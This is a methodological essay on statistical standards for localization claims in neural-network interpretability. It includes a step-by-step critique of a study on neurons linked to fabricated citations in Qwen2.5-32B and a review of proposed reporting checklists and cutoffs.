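Neuroscientists have tested localization claims on a larger scale. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported what happened when 70 teams independently analyzed the same brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, and no two teams used the same sequence of steps. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect. The teams' statistical maps were often similar before they applied a threshold, so much of the disagreement came from how teams decided what counted as active. The same problem arises when researchers choose a cutoff for which edges belong to a circuit in a neural network.

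In 2022, Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues examined sample size by correlating measures of brain structure and function with traits such as cognitive ability, using scans of about 50,000 people. The median correlation was about 0.01 in size, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people, while a typical brain-imaging study had about 25. This result concerns differences between people, so it doesn't mean that studies of how individual brains respond to a task need thousands of participants. The corresponding claims in interpretability are about differences between models, such as whether larger models plan further ahead, and researchers rarely have more than a few dozen models to test them on.

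Claims about a single network are easier to test than claims from brain imaging, because a researcher can copy the network, record every activation, and remove any component and then restore it exactly. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues needed 70 teams to see how much the choice of analysis mattered, but Mahale ran 15,840 analyses of one circuit task in a single study. Jacopin ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card, and Jiang and Zhang's main experiments took about 170 hours of GPU time. When researchers have the model and the code, the computing required is seldom a good reason to leave a localization claim untested.

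Lack of access can still prevent a retest. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the feature dictionary Anthropic used are proprietary, so outside researchers can look for rhyme planning in other models but can't rerun the original experiment.

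## One study of fake-citation neurons, checked step by step

Readers can sometimes check a localization claim from a paper's published numbers alone, as they can with an April 2026 study of fake citations. Language models often cite papers that don't exist, or give the wrong authors or year for real ones. The researchers generated 108,000 references with nine models and checked five fields in each: title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI (a code that identifies the paper). They then looked for the source of the errors in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers and 1,769,472 MLP neurons.

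They concluded that errors in different fields have different internal sources, and that each field has a small set of neurons that promotes its errors.

### Precautions the researchers took

The study avoids several of the mistakes described in earlier sections. Its prompts covered 50 computer science topics, and the researchers kept each topic entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. A model asked about one topic many times will often cite the same papers, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training examples in the test set.

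They chose neurons with an elastic net followed by stability selection, which handles similar neurons better than a single lasso does. When they repeated the selection with shuffled labels, no neuron passed. They compared intervening on the chosen neurons with intervening on random ones, and checked that the model's output still had the right format. They repeated the probing on a second model, Mistral-Small-24B. Their appendix gives the results in enough detail for readers to redo most of the statistics.

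### Trends across layers

For each field, the researchers trained probes at different depths to tell correct entries from false ones, and calculated the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its probe's AUROC. For DOIs the correlation was 0.763, with p = 3.87 × 10⁻⁷. A standard test gives that p-value for a correlation of this size across 32 independent points. Every layer number in the appendix is even, so the researchers apparently probed every second layer and counted each probed layer as an observation.

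Because neighboring layers have similar scores, the effective number of layers is smaller than 32. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* puts this effective number, $m$, in place of the number of points in a standard t-test:

$$T = r\sqrt{\frac{m-2}{1-r^2}},$$

with $m - 2$ degrees of freedom. Estimating $m$ would require the full curves, so the table shows two plausible values. If neighboring probed layers have a correlation of about 0.5, there are about 20 effective layers, and if it is 0.8, there are about 8.

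| Field | Correlation with depth | Published p | p with 20 effective layers | p with 8 effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 0.763 | 0.0000004 | 0.00009 | 0.03 |
| Authors | 0.600 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Title | 0.554 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Year | −0.516 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Venue | 0.371 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

With 8 effective layers, only the DOI trend is significant at the 0.05 level, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five fields. These p-values are rough because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations between series without a trend, and depth increases with every layer.

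The claim that the fields differ depends on comparing these trends, which the researchers did with Fisher's z-test. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) found in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that this test is unreliable for data like these, because correlation between successive values biases its standard error. With 8 effective layers, the p-value for the difference between DOI and Year rises from the published p < 0.001 to 0.01, and the p-value for DOI and Venue rises from 0.02 to 0.33.

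The paper also reports a permutation test that shuffles the field labels of individual layer scores. This breaks up the smooth curves, so the shuffled correlations probably vary less than those of real curves would. Shuffling whole curves wouldn't help either, because it would only assign the same five correlations to different fields. A better test would recalculate all five trends on resampled topics. Year may well behave differently from the other fields, since it is the only one whose scores fall with depth, but the published tests make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

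### The best layer for each field

The appendix also gives a 95% interval for the layer where each field's probe scored highest.

| Field | Highest layer | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Authors | 46 | 44 to 46 |
| DOI | 48 | 46 to 48 |
| Title | 64 | 62 to 64 |
| Venue | 4 | 4 to 48 |

The researchers describe these as bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples, with random noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to break ties. They don't say what they resampled, and the meaning of the intervals depends on it.

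They may have resampled the layers, drawing 32 scores with replacement from the original 32. Each layer's score would stay fixed, so an AUROC of 0.80 would count the same whether it came from a hundred references or a hundred thousand, and the interval would be equally wide in both cases. The interval would reflect how the scores happen to be ranked, not how much they might change with new data.

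However, the published intervals are too narrow to have come from resampling the 32 layers. Any given layer is missing from $(1 - 1/32)^{32}$, or 36%, of such resamples. The highest layer for Year would therefore differ from layer 2 in more than a third of them, so a 95% interval couldn't contain layer 2 alone. The intervals for Authors, DOI and Title contain two layers each, and both would be missing from about 13% of resamples, so those intervals are impossible too.

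Perhaps the researchers only added noise to fixed scores. This would fit the odd result for Venue, where layer 4 scored highest in the observed data but the median top layer across resamples was 36, as could happen if several layers were almost tied. But then the width of the interval would depend on their choice of 0.001, not on the amount of data.

That choice is probably based on too small a difference. Qwen's share of the references is about 12,000. Suppose the test set held a fifth of them, half correct and half false. An AUROC of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.009. If two layers' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.003. The added noise produces a difference of only 0.0014, less than half that standard error. A fifth of the topics is only ten topics, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger.

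The cluster bootstrap would measure that uncertainty. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes it for medical tests that measure the same subjects repeatedly. For citations, the researcher would resample whole test topics, recalculate the AUROC at every layer, and record which layer had the highest. With more topics, the scores would vary less between resamples, so the interval would narrow.

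Even a well-measured peak would not show where an error originates. The probe for year did best at layer 2, where the activations contain little beyond the tokens themselves, so the probe may have learned which years are more often wrong.

### How many of the neurons could be false

The researchers measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output with the score that Gao and colleagues used for H-Neurons. They fitted the elastic net to 20 random resamples, each half the size of the data. They kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the resamples and that had positive weights, meaning that higher scores went with false entries. This left 224 neurons for Title, 129 for Year, 78 for Authors, 51 for Venue and 30 for DOI.

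They write that the expected number of false selections is well below one, citing the stability-selection bound. With a threshold of 0.6 and 1,769,472 candidates, it is

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2 \times 0.6 - 1) \times 1{,}769{,}472} = \frac{q^2}{353{,}894},$$

where $q$ is the average number of neurons selected per resample. This is below one only if $q$ is less than about 595. The researchers don't report $q$, so readers can't check their statement.

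The published counts give a minimum for $q$, the average number of neurons selected per resample. A neuron had to be selected in at least 13 of the 20 resamples to pass, so the 224 Title neurons alone contribute at least about 146 to that average. The bound for Title is therefore at least 0.06. Neurons with negative weights and neurons that fell short of the threshold would raise it. If $q$ were 2,000, the bound would be 11, which is small relative to Title's 224 neurons but large relative to DOI's 30.

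Fixing $q$ in advance avoids the problem. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, recommend choosing an acceptable number of false selections and a threshold, then calculating $q$ from them. In this study, the elastic net could have stopped at 594 neurons in each resample.

Twenty resamples are also few. Faletto and Bien point out that the original theory uses every possible half of the data, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 random halves enough in practice. With 20, a neuron that the elastic net would select in half of all possible resamples passes the 60% threshold 13% of the time, and one it would select in 70% of them fails 23% of the time. With 100, both error rates fall to about 2%. *Variable selection with error control* proves that its version of the bound holds for any number of resamples, provided that they come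 in pairs that split the data in two, so ten such pairs would have kept a guarantee with only 20 fits.

The bound assumes independent examples, but references on the same topic are related. If both halves contain references from every topic, a neuron that responds to a peculiarity of one topic can be selected repeatedly. Drawing half of the topics instead of half of the references would prevent this.

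The shuffled labels have a similar limitation. Title accuracy ranged from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others, and the first two references in a list were more reliable than later ones. A neuron that responds to familiar topics, or to the start of a list, could predict errors without contributing to them. Shuffling labels across all references removes those associations too, so such a neuron would pass with the real labels and fail with the shuffled ones. Shuffling only among references with the same topic and list position would be a stricter control.

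### Whether each field has its own neurons

The selected neurons tend to lie at different depths for different fields. Two thirds of the DOI neurons are in the first third of the network, while 60% of the Authors neurons are in the middle third. But the probe scores can suggest a different depth for a field's errors than the neurons do. DOI's probe scores rise with depth and peak at layer 48, although most of its neurons are early. Year shows the opposite pattern, with probe scores that peak at layer 2 and nearly half of its neurons in the last third. Both results can be correct, because probes read the accumulated residual stream, while the neuron scores measure each layer's own contribution. Anyone claiming that errors in a field arise at a particular depth would have to explain the difference.

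Different lists of neurons are also weak evidence of different mechanisms, since the lists can change even when the task doesn't. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) took five models and selected neurons in each that predict errors in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. When they repeated a selection with only a new random seed, the average Jaccard index between the old and new lists was 0.467. To show that Title and DOI errors involve different neurons, the fake-citation researchers would need to show that the Title and DOI lists overlap less than two lists for the same citation field do.

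The transfer results are better evidence. In Qwen, a probe trained on one field did little better than chance on the others. Similarly, Vaddi and Vaddi found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563 when they tested a classifier on a domain it wasn't trained on. But a probe could fail to transfer between fields simply because the text looks different, since a title consists of words and a DOI mostly of digits and symbols. Transfer was noticeably better in Mistral, which suggests that the separation between fields depends on the model.

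The study also doesn't test whether the selected neurons detect false citations better than random ones. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for H-Neurons. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, made it for false answers to medical questions in four models, drawing random neurons from the layer where detection worked best. Selected neurons did better mainly in sets smaller than about 50. With around 300 neurons, random sets did just as well, and 500 random neurons reached AUROCs of 0.763 to 0.859, within 0.007 of the best probe in every model. The Title list has 224 neurons, so good detection alone wouldn't show that they are special.

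### Amplifying and suppressing the neurons

The study's strongest evidence comes from changing the neurons' activations while the model writes citations. The researchers multiplied the activations by 2 or 4 to amplify the neurons, and by 0.5 or 0 to suppress them. Each condition used ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, for a total of about 100 references.

Multiplying by 4 lowered accuracy in the targeted field for all five sets. Title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 4.7%, far too large a drop to be chance. Multiplying by 2 also lowered accuracy in all five fields, but by smaller amounts, as expected if the neurons contribute to errors.

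The researchers tested the five drops with a one-sided signed-rank test and got p = 0.031. This is the smallest value possible with five pairs, and any five drops would give it, however small. The five fields also aren't independent, because all five drops are measured against the same baseline references. If the baseline happened to be unusually accurate, every drop is too large.

Suppressing random neurons also lowered accuracy in every field, so it gave the same p-value of 0.031. The researchers did not amplify random neurons. This is the most important missing control, because multiplying any 224 neurons by 4 might disrupt the model.

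The effects were also less specific to each field than the neurons' labels suggest. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after multiplying each set by 4.

| Neurons amplified | Change in their own field | Largest drop in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Title | −71.6 | −52.2 (DOI) |
| Authors | −9.0 | −16.7 (Venue) |
| Year | −20.8 | −12.5 (Title) |
| Venue | −9.6 | −20.9 (DOI) |
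| DOI | −16.5 | none |

The Authors neurons and the Venue neurons each damaged another field more than their own. The Title neurons damaged every field, perhaps because a made-up title has no correct authors or DOI. Only the DOI neurons damaged just their own field.

Suppression matters more in practice because it might prevent errors. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised accuracy by 6.5 points for Title and 6.2 for Authors, barely changed it for DOI (+0.6), and lowered it for Year (−2.0) and Venue (−6.1). The researchers don't report a test of these five changes, but the signed-rank test gives p = 0.31. With 100 references per condition, the gains for Title and Authors each have a standard error of about 5.7 points, even if every reference is independent. Amplifying the DOI neurons, which should have made citations worse, also raised Authors accuracy by 6.2 points.

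The researchers did compare suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random ones. The selected neurons did better in four fields, and the researchers dropped Venue as a tie because the results were 35.1% and 35.2%. The test gave p = 0.062, which they say narrowly missed 0.05 because the sample was small. But 0.062 is the smallest p-value that four pairs can give, so the test could not have reached 0.05. Keeping Venue as a small negative difference gives the same p-value.

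Suppressing the selected neurons beat suppressing random ones by an average of 8.6 points. Only 1.0 point of this was an improvement over the unmodified model. The other 7.6 points came from random suppression making citations worse, a surprisingly large effect for so few neurons. Random suppression lowered Title accuracy by 16.4 points. The results table gives one random baseline for all five fields, although the neuron sets range from 30 to 224 neurons, and it doesn't show how much the five random trials varied. If one or two unlucky draws caused most of the damage, the selected neurons' advantage would nearly disappear without them.

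Vankadaru and colleagues made a similar comparison across 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction, although some had fewer than 50 false answers and little power. Their models and steering methods differed from those in the citation study, so their result doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to ask for a stronger control.

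Treating topics instead of fields as the observations could get more from the citation study's existing outputs. With ten topics, the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/1,024, and each field could be tested separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are detectable inside the model | Probes tested on new topics, with similar results in a second model | Linear probes can detect false entries in all five fields in two models |
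| Each field has a separate error signal | Poor transfer between fields in Qwen, better transfer in Mistral | In Qwen, a probe trained on one field's errors does not reliably detect another's |
| Fields follow different trends across layers | Tests that treat 32 layers as independent | Probe scores rose with depth for four fields and fell for Year, but the differences need testing across topics |
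| Each field's signal peaks at a particular layer | Intervals from an unspecified resampling method | These layers scored highest in this sample, with unknown uncertainty |
| A small set of neurons is responsible for each field's errors | Stability selection with 20 resamples and an unreported $q$; shuffled labels | These neurons repeatedly helped to predict errors, but others may predict them equally well |
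| The neurons promote errors | Lower accuracy in all five fields after amplification, without amplified random neurons for comparison | Amplifying these neurons makes citations less accurate, often in several fields |
| Suppressing the neurons reduces errors | Gains in three of five fields, p = 0.31 | Suppression has not been shown to improve citations |

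## What a localization claim should report

Two more sentences in the fake-citation paper would have let readers check its error bound and interpret its intervals for the best layers. Several groups have proposed reporting standards for papers like this. Some set numerical cutoffs, while others require disclosures or outside review.

### Proposed cutoffs

| Test | Cutoff | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
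| Overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples | Mean Jaccard index above 0.8 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Overlap between neuron selections from at least 5 bootstrap samples | Mean Jaccard index of at least 0.7 | Cavus and colleagues |
| Share of selected neurons that have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | At most about 30% | Cavus and colleagues |
| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top with a squared penalty | At least 50% | Cavus and colleagues |
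| Share of defensible analyses that give the same statement | At least 80%, 90% or 95% | Mahale |

Méloux and colleagues treat circuits as estimates, so they also recommend reporting how much a circuit's error rate varies between resamples. They would still allow a circuit below the 0.8 threshold to be published, with a warning about its reliability. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it.

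Cavus and colleagues designed their tests to target the lasso's instability. They describe their cutoffs as empirical guidelines rather than principled bounds. They set no cutoff for the comparison with random neurons, and they treat overlap between datasets and models as a warning sign only when it is near zero.

Mahale starts from the purpose of an audit, which is that two competent analysts should reach the same conclusion. If $n_c$ of $N$ defensible specifications lead to statement $c$, the level of agreement is the share of the most common statement,

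$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N},$$

and the statement is acceptable at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$. Mahale chose tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% before the main run, as levels that a body certifying AI systems might plausibly accept. They are a judgment about regulators, not a statistical result. In Mahale's own grid, the most common statement had a share of 41%. A simplified statement with only two possible versions reached 73%, which also fails.

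### When a cutoff gives the wrong answer

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 have about 89% of their edges in common. The index can fall below 0.8 even when the circuits don't differ in any important way. Suppose a circuit has ten edges. Six are always the same, and each of the other four is one of two interchangeable edges, chosen by chance. Two such circuits share eight edges on average, and their mean Jaccard index is 0.68, below both proposed cutoffs. Counting each interchangeable pair as one unit gives an index of 1.

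The effect of one changed neuron on the Jaccard index also depends on the size of the selection. Replacing one neuron in a set of ten gives an index of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a set of four gives 3/5, or 0.60. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore allows one replacement in a set of ten but none in a set of four.

Large circuits have the opposite problem. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $f$ of the model's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about

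$$\frac{f}{2 - f},$$

which is 0.82 when $f$ is 0.9. Two meaningless circuits of that size would pass the test. For a circuit with 1% of the edges, the value is only 0.005, so this matters little for the small circuits that researchers usually want. Reporting the chance value next to the measured one would make either case clear.

Agreement between analyses can also be uninformative. Mahale's large random circuits all produced the same statement, so they would satisfy even the strictest tolerance. Vague statements pass more easily than precise ones, and a researcher can raise the agreement by declaring fewer analyses defensible. Mahale's protocol limits this by requiring a citation for every option, a published program that turns circuits into statements, and a count of the specifications that produced no circuit. The researcher still decides which published options to include.

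Error bounds can fail in the same way. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding predictive features in DNA sequences, reports selection frequencies from 100 half-samples and the stability-selection bound on false selections. With about ten candidates, the bound can exceed the number of candidates, and the tool's report includes a warning when the bound is uninformative. Localization studies often compare about that many layers. If a procedure selects 6 of 12 layers in each half-sample and the threshold is 0.6, the bound is 15 false selections, which is more than the number of layers. The selection frequencies are still worth reporting.

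### Disclosure and outside review

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers declare what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The formal notation is optional, but researchers should be able to state these choices if asked. They should then report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is, and how it compares with results from null models such as randomized networks. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper sets no cutoff for stability.

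Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist that covers the quantity measured, the strength of the evidence, the strength of the claim, whether those two strengths match, the alternatives that remain, the variations tested, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. Their annotations show why authors should state the strength of a claim explicitly. When seven language models used the same written rules to classify 186 claims as associational, causal or mechanistic, all seven agreed on only 34% of the claims.

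Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want every paper with a causal claim to include a numbered list of the assumptions behind it. For activation patching, these might be that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric captures the behavior of interest. Each assumption would come with a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of evidence that would count against it.

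Lin and Liu looked for such a section in 30 papers and found none, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so this is weak evidence about what the papers contain. A smaller audit, in which one coder examined the main text of ten papers, also found none. They acknowledge that authors could fill such sections with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to watch for it.

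In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that a checklist isn't enough because problems often emerge after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn the same mathematical operations. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of particular figures, and develop guidelines from these posts.

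Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the published patching results on new prompts but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components reported as important have almost no effect. They would not have found this by only repeating the original analysis. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and they present their guidelines as guides, not proof of correctness. Their platform is still a proposal and has no users.

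### A standard for each strength of claim

These proposals are compatible, but most set the same requirements for claims of very different strength. Huang instead ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effects, specific contributions, and a full account of a component's role.

Other fields have also begun to match claims to evidence. *REDE* (2026), a framework for studies of gene activity, lists the minimum evidence for each kind of claim and the wording a study may use without it. For example, researchers who find the same genes in both halves of one dataset may call the set stable within that dataset, but not replicated. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) sets similar rules for measurements of brain structure, and requires a study to show that its ranking of regions is stable before claiming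 that some are more important than others.

A standard for localization claims can use four levels: decodable, causally effective, specific and unique. At every level, a paper should report:

- the independent unit, such as a template, topic or model, and how many of them the study used;
- how many components the researchers scored, and every metric, ablation method and setting they tried, including any they dropped;
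- the correction for multiple comparisons and the tests it covers;
- which data they used to choose the component and which to measure it;
- how often each component was selected across resamples of the independent units, and which components the data can't distinguish from the best.

The remaining requirements depend on the claim.

| Claim | Result on held-out data | Controls | Second dataset and model |
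|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable: the activations contain the information | Probe score with its interval | Shuffled labels, randomized copies of the network, and a classifier that uses only surface features such as word counts | The same probe on text from another source, and a newly trained probe in another model |
| Causally effective: changing the component changes the behavior | Average change with its interval, for a stated metric and replacement | Many random sets with the same number of components in each layer, and a second ablation method | The same components on other prompts, and a new selection in another model |
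| Specific: the component affects this behavior more than others | Effect on the target minus effect on control behaviors, with its interval | The same difference for matched random sets, using control tasks the model can do | The same comparison on other prompts and control tasks, and in another model |
| Unique: nothing else in the model does the job | Performance without the component, and the best performance other components can achieve without it | New searches that exclude the component, using more than one search method | The same searches on other prompts and in another model |

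A component must causally affect a behavior to be specific to it, but it can have that effect without being decodable by a linear probe. The scope of a claim is separate from its strength, so a paper about one deployed model can claim specificity without testing a second model, as long as it doesn't extend the claim to other models.

Showing that a circuit is unique is rarely a realistic goal. Joshi and colleagues point out that finding a circuit that changes a behavior proves only that such a circuit exists. If a new search that excludes this circuit finds another that works, the first circuit is not unique. If the search finds nothing, the result covers only the alternatives it could have found. Joshi and colleagues also note that a phrase like "the circuit" can imply uniqueness even when researchers use it only as a name. Writing "a circuit" avoids this implication.

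### An example report

The table below describes an invented study of landmark recall in Model X, which has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. Head 14.3 is head 3 in layer 14.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Model X, heads in layers 14 and 15 contribute to landmark recall |
| Level | Causally effective |
| Independent unit | Sentence template: 60 for choosing heads and 60 others for measuring them, each with 10 landmarks |
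| Search | Patched all 1,024 heads, measured the logit difference, and kept the three heads with the largest average effects |
| Selected heads | 14.3, 15.7 and 15.9 |
| Selection frequency in 1,000 bootstrap samples of templates | 14.3 in 97%, 15.7 in 58%, 15.9 in 52%, 15.2 in 46%, no other head above 20%; at least one of 15.7 and 15.2 in 98% |
| Held-out effect | Logit difference falls from 3.20 by 1.10 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.28) |
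| Second ablation method | Replacing outputs with their averages: 0.93 (0.75 to 1.11) |
| Matched controls | 1,000 random sets with one head from layer 14 and two from layer 15: average 0.12, maximum 0.71, p = 0.001 |
| Specificity | Effect is larger than on recalling authors by 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.52); 14% of matched sets have at least as large a difference, p = 0.14 |
| Correction | Holm, for the two p-values above: 0.002 and 0.14 |
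| Second dataset | Same heads, 40 questions written by people: 0.74 (0.48 to 1.00) |
| Second model | New selection in Model Y, which has 40 layers: heads in layers 20 and 21, effect 0.60 (0.37 to 0.83) |
| Not tested | Whether other heads can do the same job |

Two selections of three heads from this study would have a Jaccard index of roughly 0.5, so the result would fail both proposed stability cutoffs. Head 14.3 is nearly always selected, but the other two heads vary, although they nearly always include at least one of heads 15.7 and 15.2. The researchers can therefore name head 14.3 and the pair with some confidence, but they have little reason to single out head 15.9.

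Calling these "landmark heads" would be a mistake, because there is only weak evidence that they matter more for landmarks than for authors. Results from the second model support the claim that some heads contribute to landmark recall, but not a claim about layers 14 and 15 in other models.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before running the study. Mahale did this with a timestamped plan in a public code repository and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. Mahale also kept a separate append-only log of every departure from the plan, noting whether the affected result had already been seen.

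A plan prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but the planned analysis can still be misleading. In Mahale's study, holding circuit size fixed reversed the result of the planned comparison with random circuits. A good plan should therefore allow additional analyses, which the paper should label as additional.

Pre-registration is also easier to abuse in interpretability than in medicine. An ablation experiment on a small model may take minutes, so a researcher could secretly run it before registering a prediction, and the timestamp wouldn't reveal this. Doing the same with a clinical trial would be much harder. Testing the claim on data the researcher can't see is more convincing. Lan and colleagues recommend MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that keeps some of its test data private. A researcher could also register a prediction about a model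 that a company has not yet released.

Evidence from other fields suggests that registration changes published results more than checklists do. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other changes over the same period may explain part of this drop.

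In a 2021 study of psychology papers, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96% of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports, which journals review and accept before the researchers collect data. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Reporting checklists have a more mixed record. Brain researchers have had a detailed one since the mid-2010s, called COBIDAS after the committee that wrote it for the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. It covers topics from experimental design to statistics and data sharing. The best evidence on whether checklists work comes from medicine and animal research. A 2012 Cochrane review compared medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, with journals that didn't. Reporting was more complete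 in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

In a randomized trial published in 2019, the journal *PLOS ONE* required some researchers submitting animal studies to complete a checklist called ARRIVE. No paper complied with the checklist fully, with or without this requirement. A checklist for localization claims would probably also need some way to check compliance. Part of that checking can be automated. Mahale wrote a program that compares every number in the manuscript with the stored results.

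### Exploratory findings

Most of the proposals accept that these requirements would slow down a young field, in which researchers need to try many ideas quickly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist shouldn't discourage exploration or make publication harder. Lan and colleagues want minimal requirements that researchers can revise. They expect guidelines for general techniques such as activation patching to stay useful even as particular methods change.

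Labels would let researchers publish early findings without overstating them:

- Exploratory: the researchers chose and measured the component on the same data, or changed the analysis after seeing the results.
- Tested: the effect held up on data they had not used for selection, with an analysis they had fixed in advance.
- Replicated: the effect also held up on a second dataset or model, which the paper names.

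A report of an exploratory finding would need only to label it as exploratory and state the independent unit and the number of components and settings tried. This takes one or two sentences and no new experiments. Jacopin's study of rhyming did something similar by labeling the stricter counts as exploratory.

The label should appear wherever the claim does, including the abstract. Joshi and colleagues found wording stronger than the evidence about as often in the rest of the paper as in the abstract.

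### What the checks cost

These checks take little compute on small models. Huang's entire experiment on GPT-2 small, including the held-out test and 2,000 control sets, took 199 seconds on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The DistilGPT2 version took 58 seconds, and the larger run that weakened the specificity claim took 429 seconds.

The bootstrap also takes little compute when a method scores every component separately on each prompt. Scores for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes, so the researcher can save them and recalculate the averages for 100 resamples without running the network again. Step-by-step searches such as ACDC have to be rerun in full for each resample.

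Cavus and colleagues say each of their diagnostics requires at most one more fit of the regression, but their bootstrap test requires at least five. That is still little work compared with collecting ten answers to each of 2,000 questions.

Comparisons with randomized networks can also take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some null models require no more than a single forward pass. For a single test, 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the trained network beats all of them.

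Compute requirements rise quickly for large models and exact methods. Méloux and colleagues used exact patching on every edge only in GPT-2 small because doing so in larger models required too much compute. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checks may be impractical for the largest models. Mahale's grid required 1,320 circuit searches, not counting those that crashed, and few researchers could repeat that on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

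Researchers with limited compute should first test the choices that matter most. In Mahale's study, the evaluation metric mattered more than the random sample of prompts. Three metrics and two ablation methods give only six combinations to test, and the same circuit search can often be used for several metrics. Researchers can also run the most compute-intensive checks only on the claim they intend to publish. Even with just ten resamples, they should report how often each component is selected. A component selected in all ten has a selection rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish it from one that appears in half of them.
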